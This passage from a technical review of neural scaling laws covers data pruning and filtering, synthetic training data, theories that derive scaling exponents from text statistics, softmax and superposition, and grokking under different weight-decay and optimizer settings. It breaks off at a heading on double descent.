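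If the fraction of examples kept, f, stays fixed as the pool grows, error first drops exponentially and then returns to the 1/α law, with the same exponent but a better prefactor. This happens because the kept examples fill a band of fixed width around the boundary, and once the student's remaining uncertainty is narrower than that band, most of them are predictable again. For error to keep falling exponentially, f has to shrink as the pool grows.

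Suppose that error is 10% with a million examples. With random examples, it falls in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, while with good selection it halves with each additional million. If a pruned set does no better than the whole pool it came from, the pool must contain at least as many examples as random selection would need to reach the same error.

| Examples kept | Error, random examples | Error, selected examples | Smallest pool | Largest share kept |
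| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 10% | 10% | 1 million | 100% |
| 2 million | 7.1% | 5% | 4 million | 50% |
| 3 million | 5.8% | 2.5% | 16 million | 19% |
| 4 million | 5.0% | 1.25% | 64 million | 6% |
| 5 million | 4.5% | 0.63% | 256 million | 2% |

Under these assumptions, pruning saves compute in the final training run, but somebody still has to collect as much data as the power law requires.

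The scores must also be very accurate. If the probe's weights differ from the teacher's by an angle θ, the examples it ranks as hardest cluster around the wrong boundary. With a large pool, Sorscher and colleagues found no further benefit from keeping less than 24% of the data when θ is 10°, or less than 46% when it is 20°. A probe that is 10° off misclassifies only 5.6% of inputs, so error soon returns to power-law scaling even with a fairly good probe.

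### Tests on images

Sorscher and colleagues tested the theory with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), SVHN (digits from house numbers) and ImageNet. As predicted, keeping hard examples helped when the initial dataset was large and hurt when it was small. On all three datasets, error fell faster than a power law when they pruned larger initial datasets more heavily. On SVHN, a power law limited the gains when the probe had trained for 4 epochs (passes over the data), but not when it had trained for 40.

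In another test, a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on 10% of CIFAR-10 did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all of it. This fits the theory, because a pretrained network already has a rough solution and gains little from easy examples.

The image results are weaker evidence than the perceptron theory. Each dataset is finite, so every pruning curve ends at the error of the full dataset. If hard examples give worse results than random ones at small sizes, their curve must therefore be steeper overall, even if pruning never helps. Pruning helps only where the pruned data beat an equal number of random examples. On ImageNet, the best pruning scores allowed training on about 80% of the images with little loss of accuracy, which a better prefactor could also explain.

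The same paper compared ten scores on ImageNet. Most beat random pruning, but few matched full-data accuracy on a much smaller subset. One of the best was memorization, which measures how much an example's presence in the training set raises the probability of its correct label. Memorization takes a lot of computation. A score that takes much less groups images by the features of a network trained without labels and treats those far from any group's center as hard. It did about as well as memorization as long as at least 70–80% of the images were kept. All ten scores made the classes less balanced, which Sorscher and colleagues had to correct. They also note that ImageNet's makers had already removed many uninformative images, so the dataset may be harder to prune than raw data.

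### Why scores fail under strong pruning

Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that score-based pruning cannot beat a power law when it keeps about 30% of the data or less. They define score-based pruning as any method that scores examples individually and keeps the best-scoring share. Guo and colleagues had already shown in experiments that most such methods do worse than random pruning in this range.

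The cause is a change in the data distribution. Pruning by score keeps only examples from the region with the best scores, so the network learns nothing about the rest. The weights that minimize the loss on this region can differ from those that minimize it on all the data, and collecting more examples does not remove the difference. Random pruning avoids the problem because its subset has the same distribution as the pool.

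Noisy labels make this worse. GraNd, a common score, favors examples that produce large gradients, which here means examples whose label is far from the predicted probability. If the correct label is 1 with 90% probability and the model predicts 0.9, an input labeled 1 is only 0.1 away from the prediction, while one labeled 0 is 0.9 away. Heavy pruning therefore keeps the unusual labels. In a two-dimensional illustration, keeping 20% of the data reversed the typical labels on the two sides of the boundary.

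For binary classification with sufficiently flexible models, Ayed and Hayou prove that if the share of data kept falls below some threshold, pruning with any score that uses uncertain labels leaves the error above the best achievable value, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not cover scores that ignore labels, but for every score-based method there is some dataset on which strong pruning does worse than random selection. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which agreed with the theory, three common scores generally did worse than random pruning when less than 30% of the data was kept, although one of them roughly matched random pruning when computed after a single epoch.

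The perceptron result still holds because it applies under different conditions. The teacher never mislabels an example, and the number of weights grows in proportion to the data, whereas Ayed and Hayou keep the model fixed as the data grow. In their experiments, GraNd beat the power law on noise-free data with a linear boundary, but it performed poorly under strong pruning when the boundary was nonlinear or the data were noisy. Better scores might extend the range over which pruning works, as the longer-trained probe did on SVHN, but computing the CIFAR scores at epoch 10 instead of 5 made little difference.

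Ayed and Hayou propose using part of the data budget for random examples from the discarded region and giving them more weight in the loss. With 20% of the pool kept and a tenth of that budget random, each random example counts 41 times as much as a selected one. This removes the permanent error. In a simple classification task with moderate pruning, the corrected method needed only a third to a half as much data as random selection, but random selection was still better when 10% was kept. It is not yet known whether the correction can beat a power law. From the third row on, the fast curve in the table above requires keeping less than 20% of the pool, and ordinary scores are least reliable when so little is kept.

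### Filtering text for language models

Filters for web text usually try to remove bad documents rather than redundant ones, and the best share to keep rises with compute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of a web collection, ranked by how well documents match the target tasks. The strictest filter gave the best benchmark accuracy at small budgets, and looser filters overtook it as budgets grew. The best percentage to keep followed

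F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25

where C is training compute in FLOPs. This gives 4% at 10^20 FLOPs, 13% at 10^22 and 40% at 10^24.

The perceptron theory implies the opposite, that it is best to keep a smaller share of the data as the pool grows. But its labels are always correct, so pruning removes only examples that add little, while web filters also discard text that a larger model can still learn from. The shift to looser filters was much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained on more tokens, which suggests that model size is the main reason for the shift.

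Strict filters have a further disadvantage when data are limited, because training has to repeat the small clean dataset that remains. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, report that Muennighoff and colleagues found diminishing returns after about four passes over the same text, and that Goyal and colleagues showed for image-and-text models that the best filter threshold depends on compute. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) presents a scaling law that accounts for repetition when one source in a mixture is scarce.

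Mohri and colleagues then tested whether large models need filters. They took a random 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. They varied model size and the number of passes over the data to find the lowest loss each version could give. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. Models with 15 million parameters never did as well with the unfiltered sample as with four of the filtered versions.

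The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better when the researchers added documents with their words in random order, in amounts up to twice the size of the original sample or more. Shuffled documents were still useful because they show which words occur together. However, the added text removed the model's advantage on the first word of a document, since there are no earlier words from which to tell whether the text is shuffled.

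With a larger data pool, a model must train for longer before unfiltered data outperform filtered data. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data outperformed data from a standard filter after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. For a Common Crawl pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that this would happen near 10^30 FLOPs, about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite. This prediction extends the trend to a pool 24,000 times larger than any they tested, so the compute estimate is much less certain than the direction of the trend. Filters remain useful at current compute budgets, but a gain measured in small models may shrink or reverse in large ones.

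### Better exponents or constant gains

Scaling curves for differently filtered datasets can cross even if filtering doesn't change the exponent. Repeating data can raise the lowest loss a model can reach, and benchmark accuracy doesn't necessarily follow the same scaling law as loss. Studies that fit scaling laws directly give mixed results on whether filtering changes the exponent.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a quality factor Q to the data term of the Chinchilla formula:

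L(N, D, Q) = E + A/N^a + B/(D^b Q^c)

The researchers trained models on three amounts of data, with up to half the samples damaged by replacing half of their tokens. They conclude that models tolerate damage better than simple theories predict, because c is below 1. But the effective amount of data in their formula is D × Q^(c/b), where D is the amount of data, Q is the share of undamaged samples, and b and c are fitted exponents, so the effect of damage depends on the ratio of c to b. For language modeling, b and c were both close to 0.40, so damaging half the samples was equivalent to losing about half the data. For translation, c was 0.17 and b was 0.25, so a dataset with half its samples damaged was equivalent to a clean dataset about 62% as large.

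These gains are constant by assumption, because the formula gives every quality level the same exponent b. Subramanyam and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Bansal and colleagues, who found that moderate noise in translation data shifted the scaling curves without changing the exponent.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering out tokens related to a domain the model is not supposed to learn made loss on that domain fall with a smaller power of compute. The extra compute needed to match an unfiltered model therefore grew with scale. However, the fitted power law has no loss floor, and a higher floor on the removed domain would also look like a smaller exponent. Either way, a single prefactor cannot describe the filter's effect, because the effect grows with scale.

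None of these studies shows a filter that improves the exponent of a language model's overall loss.

### Training on synthetic text

Adding synthetic text, written by other models, can also change the data distribution. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) fits a separate scaling law for each mixture of synthetic and web text, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The laws accurately predicted the losses of models trained on 200 billion tokens, so the functional form held. Training only on rephrased web text or synthetic questions and answers gave no significant advantage over Common Crawl, but mixing synthetic and web text worked much better than using synthetic text alone.

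The proportion mattered most for synthetic textbooks. A mixture that was one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one that was two-thirds textbooks did worse than web text. As with the filters, this crossing does not prove a higher exponent.

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), a study of mathematical training data, also finds a predictable curve. Improvement slowed near 300 billion tokens, and the estimated peak was at 1 trillion tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for a 3-billion-parameter model. Any scaling law with a loss floor levels off eventually, so a plateau does not mean that synthetic data break the law.

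A greater concern is model collapse, in which models can deteriorate over several generations of training on earlier models' output. Selecting which examples to train on may limit it. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) analyzes an imperfect judge that picks examples by difficulty and correctness, and derives conditions under which training on a small selected set beats training on the full one. In its ImageNet experiments, such selection could reduce collapse. A scaling law measured on synthetic text therefore depends on both the model that wrote the examples and the method used to select them.

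Data selection complicates the idea that scaling exponents come from the data and not from the recipe. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), for example, calculates a data exponent from statistics of the training text, but filtering and mixing can change those statistics. In the perceptron theory, error falls as a power law with random examples and exponentially with selected ones, even though the inputs, the teacher and the type of student are the same. An exponent determined by the data can therefore still depend on the recipe, because the recipe determines which data the network receives.

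## Explanations that trace scaling exponents to the data

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a leading hypothesis that scaling laws reflect the statistical structure of the data as well as the learning algorithm. Versions of this hypothesis start from different properties of the data.

### Dimensions, spectra and skills

Sharma and Kaplan explain the scaling exponent by the geometry of the data. A photograph with a million pixels has a million coordinates, but natural images vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie near a surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension d. If D examples cover this surface evenly, the distance between neighbors shrinks as D^(-1/d). In ten dimensions, halving this distance takes 1,024 times as many examples. A network that interpolates between examples makes errors that grow as a power of the distance between them, so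 its loss falls as D^(-c/d), where c depends on how smooth the target is and how the network interpolates.

Bahri and colleagues, among others, start from the data's spectrum, or how its variance is spread across directions. If the variance along the i-th direction falls as a power of i and the network learns the highest-variance directions first, the loss also falls as a power law.

Michaud and colleagues divide knowledge into discrete skills and assume that text requires the k-th most common skill with a frequency proportional to k^(-α). If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, starting with the most common. The loss from the skills it hasn't learned then falls as N^(-(α-1)). If data is the limit instead of parameters, the network learns every skill that appears often enough in D tokens. There are about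 D^(1/α) of these, so the loss falls as D^(-(α-1)/α).

This makes the data exponent a/(1 + a) when the size exponent is a. Chinchilla's size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, close to the fitted 0.28. But the re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues gave a data exponent of 0.37, which would require a size exponent of 0.59. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that this is far too high, and found that a size exponent of one third describes the Chinchilla models well.

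### From word frequencies to scaling laws

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derives a scaling law from word counts in three steps:

1. Zipf's law says that the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as k^(-α), with α slightly above 1.
2. Heaps' law follows from it. The number of distinct words in a text of t words grows as t^v, where v = 1/α, because new words keep turning up but less and less often.
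3. Hilberg's hypothesis then says that the total information in the text is a fixed amount per word plus a surplus that grows as t^v.

The surplus per additional word shrinks as t^(-(1-v)), which gives a data exponent of 1 − v. Dębowski illustrates this with an artificial language in which each token gives the number of a fact and its value, 0 or 1. A reader can't predict a fact's value the first time it appears but always can afterwards. The avoidable uncertainty left after t tokens is therefore proportional to the chance that the next token names a new fact.

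Compression experiments put v near 0.8 for corpora of billions of tokens, in both alphabetic and ideographic scripts. The formulas of Michaud and colleagues then give exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. The Kaplan exponents, 0.095 and 0.076, are much lower, and the Chinchilla exponents are higher. Dębowski concedes that such derivations probably cannot explain the full variety of measured exponents. The starting point is also uncertain, since word counts often give an α of about 1, which would make the scaling exponent almost zero.

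Word frequencies can also limit what a narrow network represents. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how loss falls with width in a model that predicts each token only from the one before it. The derived curves closely match experiments on two text collections.

### Predicting the exponent from two statistics of text

Nobody can list the skills that language requires, so the skill theory is hard to test directly. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, by Cagnetta, Raventós, Ganguli and Wyart, instead uses two statistics that researchers can measure in a corpus. Its theory is that a model is limited mainly by how far back in the text it can usefully look, and that more data extends this range.

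The first statistic is the decay of correlations. For every pair of tokens, one counts how much more or less often they occur n positions apart than chance would predict. The largest singular value of the resulting matrix measures the strongest correlation at that distance, and it falls as n^(-β). With P training tokens, the counts have random errors of about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect correlations only up to the distance where n^(-β) sinks to that level:

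n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

The second statistic is the conditional entropy H_n, the uncertainty about the next token that remains for an ideal predictor who sees the previous n tokens. It approaches its floor H_∞ as

H_n − H_∞ ∝ n^(-γ)

A model that makes full use of the text within its range n* then has the loss

L(P) − H_∞ ∝ P^(-γ/(2β))

The formula has no free parameters. Cagnetta and colleagues applied it to TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

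| | TinyStories | WikiText |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy decay γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation decay β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Growth of the useful range with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
| Fall in reducible loss with ten times the data | 35% | 28% |

They then trained GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on different amounts of text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions within their 95% intervals when the fits used up to the first 10 of 12 points on TinyStories and up to all 8 points on WikiText.

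A second test checks the mechanism as well as the slope. The loss for predictions from exactly n previous tokens follows a different curve for each n. If the theory is right, dividing P by n^(2β) and multiplying the loss by n^γ should make the curves overlap, and they lined up closely. But for the LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, the match looked better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, which is below the measured range.

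Measuring the statistics still took some judgment. There are too many possible contexts to count, so the researchers estimated H_n from the losses of trained models. This method could be circular, but GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models, Mamba (which is not a transformer) and a program based on n-gram counts gave consistent results. On WikiText, correlations decay in two stages, and the fit uses only the first, up to about 32 tokens.

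The match, though impressive, is weak evidence that the exponent changes with the data from one corpus to another, because the two predictions differ by only 0.044, with a combined standard error of about 0.028. Corpora whose statistics differ more would give a stronger test. The experiments do help to choose between data-based theories. Since γ corresponds to 1 − v in Hilberg's hypothesis, Dębowski's rule would give about 0.325 for TinyStories, well above the exponent that fits the curves.

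The theory also depends on the architecture, because it assumes that a model quickly learns to use all the text within its range, so that the range is the bottleneck. Cagnetta and colleagues confirmed this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens in a GPT-2-style model, but they expect it to fail in shallow networks. On artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks can do better than the theory allows. The useful range in these experiments was only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

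### Exponents from softmax and superposition

Barkeshli and colleagues observed scaling laws with data that has no explicit power law, such as random walks on graphs, so scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the exponent to softmax and the cross-entropy loss, which nearly all language models use.

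With softmax, a model can put almost all the probability on one token only by spreading its scores far apart. Let s be the size of this spread. Once the model ranks tokens correctly, most of the remaining loss comes from inputs where the top two scores nearly tie, and the share of such inputs shrinks as 1/s. Gradient descent then increases s more and more slowly:

L ≈ c/s

ds/dτ ∝ −dL/ds = c/s²

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates so far. The solution is s ∝ τ^(1/3), so the loss falls as τ^(-1/3), and halving the loss takes eight times as much training time. In single-pass training with comparable schedules, τ is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so the data exponent is also about one third.

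The argument requires peaked targets, where only a few tokens are likely at each point. In a one-layer model, Liu and colleagues found a power law for peaked targets and a nearly exponential decline for flat ones. They estimate that language is peaked enough. They also fitted the training curves of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints. For four of these models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the fitted exponents were 0.31 to 0.37. However, the spread of the scores stopped growing partway through training while the loss kept falling at the same rate, and the derivation does not cover that stage. Liu and colleagues saw the same behavior in their small model with weight decay and attribute it to a slow rotation of the weights, which they cannot yet analyze.

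*A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) allows for both rotation and noisy gradients in a one-layer model with a single correct answer for each input. It shows that the loss and the share of wrong answers both fall with an exponent of one third at a constant learning rate. If the learning rate falls as t^(-g), where t is the number of steps, the error exponent rises to (2 + g)/6 while the loss exponent falls to (1 − g)/3. With g = 0.5 these are 0.42 and 0.17, so loss and accuracy can scale differently under the same recipe.

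Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) attribute the width exponent to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and the loss from interference also falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and Gore combine these results with a third, that the loss falls as 1/ℓ with the number of layers ℓ, because similar layers average out each other's errors. For a transformer of the best shape, the size exponent is then one third and the compute exponent one sixth. They propose that architecture and data change only the coefficients as long as these mechanisms operate. Their formula fits the Chinchilla and Pythia models, but they fixed the exponents in advance and excluded some small or briefly trained models. For Pythia, they fitted the three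 constants for width, depth and irreducible loss to only six models.

### Recipe changes that would break each law

Each explanation implies that certain changes of recipe would alter the exponent.

| Source of the exponent | Changes that could alter it |
| --- | --- |
| Manifold dimension | Filtering or preprocessing that changes the dimension |
| Spectrum | Preprocessing; whether the network learns new features or keeps its initial ones |
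| Skill frequencies | Oversampling rare skills; an optimizer that does not learn common skills first |
| Word frequencies | Training text with a different distribution of words or facts |
| Correlations and entropy | A network that learns slowly within its useful range; a context window shorter than that range |
| Softmax | An output that avoids a softmax over the whole vocabulary; an optimizer that rotates weights faster than gradient descent |
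| Superposition | Settings that change how many features share dimensions, including weight decay |

An automated search could make any of these changes, but some may have less effect than the table suggests. Replacing the output softmax would leave the softmaxes inside attention, the mechanism that decides which earlier tokens to use. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that each softmax learning a peaked distribution can add its own term to the loss, with an exponent of one third. Changing the optimizer may not help either, since Lee and colleagues found tuned data exponents near one third for seven optimizers in a one-layer model.

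The depth exponent could change more readily. Liu and Gore note that it would be 3 instead of 1 if successive layers acted as small steps of one smooth process. The best models would then have a size exponent of 3/7, and the compute exponent would rise from 1/6 to 3/16. The compute multiplier relative to the old recipe would grow 5.6-fold over a millionfold increase in compute.

### Comparison with measured exponents

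The strongest support for data-based theories comes from direct comparisons of data exponents, in which Hestness and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues found almost no difference between architectures. Gundlach and colleagues did find a gap between an LSTM and transformers, but it was in compute exponents, so it does not contradict a data exponent fixed by the text. The compute exponent is ab/(a+b), where a is the size exponent and b is the data exponent, so an architecture with a larger a can raise the compute exponent, but never above b. With Chinchilla's b of 0.28, even an unlimited a would raise it only from 0.15 to 0.28.

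The LSTM may also violate the assumption that a network quickly learns to use the available context, since its gradients reached back only 32 tokens. If so, the text determines the exponent only for architectures that use context well enough. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that an undiscovered class of architectures might have larger exponents than current transformers.

The proposal of a fixed compute exponent fits the measurements less well. It predicts 0.167, but Chen and colleagues measured 0.111 for a carefully tuned standard transformer, and growing the model during training appeared to raise that exponent slightly. Liu and Gore could reply that their formula holds only for large, well-trained models, or that the estimated loss floor is wrong, but either reply would make the prediction harder to test.

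Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 apply early in training and an exponent of one third applies later. If the loss were just the sum of the two power laws, the term with the smaller exponent would dominate in the end, so the early mechanism would have to stop contributing to the loss. The two theories may instead describe different limits. Cagnetta and colleagues studied models limited only by the amount of text, while Liu and colleagues studied the number of training steps.

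All these tests cover a narrow range of training recipes. Every exponent used to test Cagnetta and colleagues' formula came from transformers, and the evidence for the one-third law comes mainly from transformers trained with Adam or AdamW.

### Pretraining loss and capability

A scaling law predicts loss, while developers mostly care about what a model can do. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the link between the two with over 6,000 model checkpoints. They plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The points for each recipe followed the curve

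L_test = K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are loss floors and K and κ are fitted constants. The researchers then changed one part of the recipe at a time and checked whether new models fell on the same curve.

Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba moved it only slightly, and model size, context length, learning rate, schedule and weight decay had almost no effect. The following averages are for models of about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

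| Training data | Mamba, text loss | Mamba, test loss | Llama, text loss | Llama, test loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.63 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 3.41 | 4.70 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.61 | 4.75 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average text loss, but their test losses differed by 0.74. About five sixths of that gap comes from one of the five tests, MMLU, which covers academic subjects. The C4 model was slightly better on two of the others. Averages also hide some effects of architecture. Mamba and Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on that dataset, but Mamba's loss on easy science questions was 0.46 lower. A smaller pair of models differed in the same direction.

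This result concerns a different regularity from the scaling exponent. A better architecture could move along the same curve with less compute. Lourie and colleagues relied on this when they compared pre-norm with post-norm transformers. But a low loss on correct answers does not guarantee that a model will answer correctly. Mamba's results on a harder science test followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of downstream tasks scaled reliably.

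The optimizer comparison was especially narrow. Mayilvahanan and colleagues excluded runs with Adam because they generally failed to converge, so the comparison covered only different settings of AdamW. Some models that used the same weights for input and output tokens departed from the usual curve, but the researchers did not establish why. They also cite work by Saunshi and colleagues, who found that gradually deepening a model during training changed how loss translated into accuracy on tasks. Chen and colleagues grow their models in a similar way, so the models' lower loss may not bring the capabilities that the usual curve predicts.

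## Training phenomena that depend on weight decay, initialization and learning rate

Some regularities concern how training proceeds or what structures form inside the network, rather than the final loss. Researchers usually discovered them under one combination of settings and learned later what happens when a setting changes. Some vanish under other settings, while others follow a rule that includes the setting as a variable, which lets researchers calculate what to expect from a new recipe.

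### Grokking

Grokking is sudden generalization long after a network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with each number represented by an arbitrary symbol. The transformer trained on half of the division table and fitted that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect.

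The delay before generalization depended on the training settings and the amount of data. On a table of permutations, when the training set covered 25–30% of the entries, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to generalization by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose together. Generalization also required a learning rate within a tenfold range. Weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes the researchers tried. But they produced the well-known million-step curve using Adam without weight decay, to show how late generalization can begin.

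Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay by the norm of the weights. Many solutions with large weights fit the training data, but the ones that generalize have a norm near some smaller value w_c. A network whose weights start with a larger norm w_0 quickly finds a solution nearby that fits the data. The gradient of the loss then almost vanishes, and mainly weight decay still moves the weights. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies them by 1 − ηλ, so the norm reaches w_c after about

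t = ln(w_0/w_c)/(ηλ)

steps. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small network that had to imitate another one. When its initial weights were half the usual size, it generalized quickly at any weight decay. When they were twice the usual size, it never generalized without decay, grokked with a decay of 0.03 and generalized quickly with a decay of 1. The team also produced grokking on handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights and cutting the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000.

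In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues derived upper and lower bounds of the same form and compared them with 293 training runs. The squared norm was 7.5 to 28.5 times larger before grokking than after it. By the formula above, shrinking the weights that much takes about 1,000 to 1,700 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and ten times as long with a weight decay of 0.1. The constants are less reliable than the form of the bounds. Under AdamW, Truong and colleagues measured shrinkage at 1.41 times the rate ηλ, while *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a rate about a quarter of that expected from plain SGD.

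In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), much of the same team then tested whether the norm causes the delay by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. The network grokked at every norm within 15% of the value at which it usually groks, so no single norm is necessary. However, raising the norm by 10% of that value roughly doubled the delay. In an attention model without normalization layers, the same increase made the delay about 4.5 times as long.

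Layer normalization changes this relationship because it makes the network's output depend much less on the overall scale of the weights. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) makes a similar point about transformers that normalize the vectors they compare in attention. In an idealized version, weight decay changes the size of the affected weights but not their direction, and only the direction affects the output.

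Too much weight decay also prevents grokking. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters grokked in 20% of runs without decay, 90% with a decay of 0.1 and none with a decay of 1. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best decay was 5 for a transformer trained with AdamW and 0.001 for a plain feed-forward network trained with SGD. The SGD runs used a learning rate 30 times as high, but the product of learning rate and best decay was still about 170 times as large for the transformer.

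The speed of grokking also depends on how weight decay enters the update. Coupled decay adds λW, the decay strength times the weights, to the gradient, so it passes through momentum and any rescaling. AdamW's decoupled decay bypasses both. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026), the slow process that ends in grokking ran about 21 times as fast with coupled decay as with decoupled decay, at a momentum of 0.95 and equal decay strength.

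### Grokking without weight decay

Networks often fail to grok without weight decay, and Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced the failure to rounding. After fitting the training data, a network can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its scores. If m is the margin of the correct score over the others combined, the loss on that example is

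log(1 + e^(−m))

In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to exactly 1 when m exceeds about 16.6. The loss and the gradient for the correct score are then both zero, so learning stops, sometimes before test accuracy has improved. This threshold is about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, even though the norm of their weights rose substantially. A second method eliminated the long delay before generalization by removing the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so the optimizer could no longer lower the loss simply by scaling them up. The delay also disappeared when they encoded each number as a random 14-digit binary vector, which makes the data harder to memorize. Training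 and test accuracy then rose together without regularization.

A falling norm is therefore not necessary for grokking. Weight decay seems to be one of several ways to stop a network from scaling up its scores indefinitely. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyzes a solvable model that groks without weight decay. The delay in this model depends on the initialization, the signal strength and the number of examples per dimension.

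*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) kept the usual loss but rewrote its calculation to avoid the rounding error. The error also caused "slingshots", sudden loss spikes that earlier researchers had linked to grokking. While rounding keeps the gradients near zero, Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the limit, Adam divides their returning gradients by a tiny number and takes a huge step. On one task without weight decay, such a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while with the corrected calculation, accuracy rose smoothly to 85%.

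With weight decay, the margin settles near log(1/ε), where ε is Adam's stability constant. At the default ε of 10^-8, the margin is about 18.4, just above the 32-bit limit, and raising ε to 10^-7 prevented the spikes. Barron and colleagues note that margins this extreme are uncommon in large-scale training, so the problem probably has little effect on language models.

Grokking also occurs outside neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), the delay before generalization is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, both in models with fixed features and in models that learn new ones. The rule therefore predicts when a model will generalize, but not how it represents the task.

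### Grokking with Muon and in language models

*Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) first reported that networks grok sooner with Muon than with AdamW. Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, attributes the speedup to the way Muon equalizes singular values. On modular addition, a one-layer transformer reached 95% test accuracy after 2,372 steps with AdamW, 1,856 with full Muon, and 1,744 with the equalizing step but without Muon's extra scaling factor. On subtraction, however, full Muon was slower than AdamW, taking 8,925 steps compared with 5,850.

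The generalization may also be less durable with Muon. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) reports that models grokked after a median of 5,400 steps with Muon and 8,300 with AdamW. But all nine Muon configurations later lost test accuracy, as did four of the seven AdamW configurations that had grokked.

Whether language models grok during pretraining depends partly on how grokking is defined, since they see most of their training text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. They found "local" delays, in which accuracy on a group of benchmark questions rose only after the loss on a related group of training texts had leveled off. They did not find the classic pattern, in which a model memorizes most of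 its training data and much later improves on most test examples at the same time. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) reports delayed generalization of grammar in models with 35 to 130 million parameters.

These delays are weaker evidence than the arithmetic experiments. OLMoE continued training on new text after its loss on the earlier texts had leveled off, and the new text may have caused the improvement. The checkpoints also came from a single training run, so Li and colleagues could not test whether weight decay sets the delay.

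### Double descent

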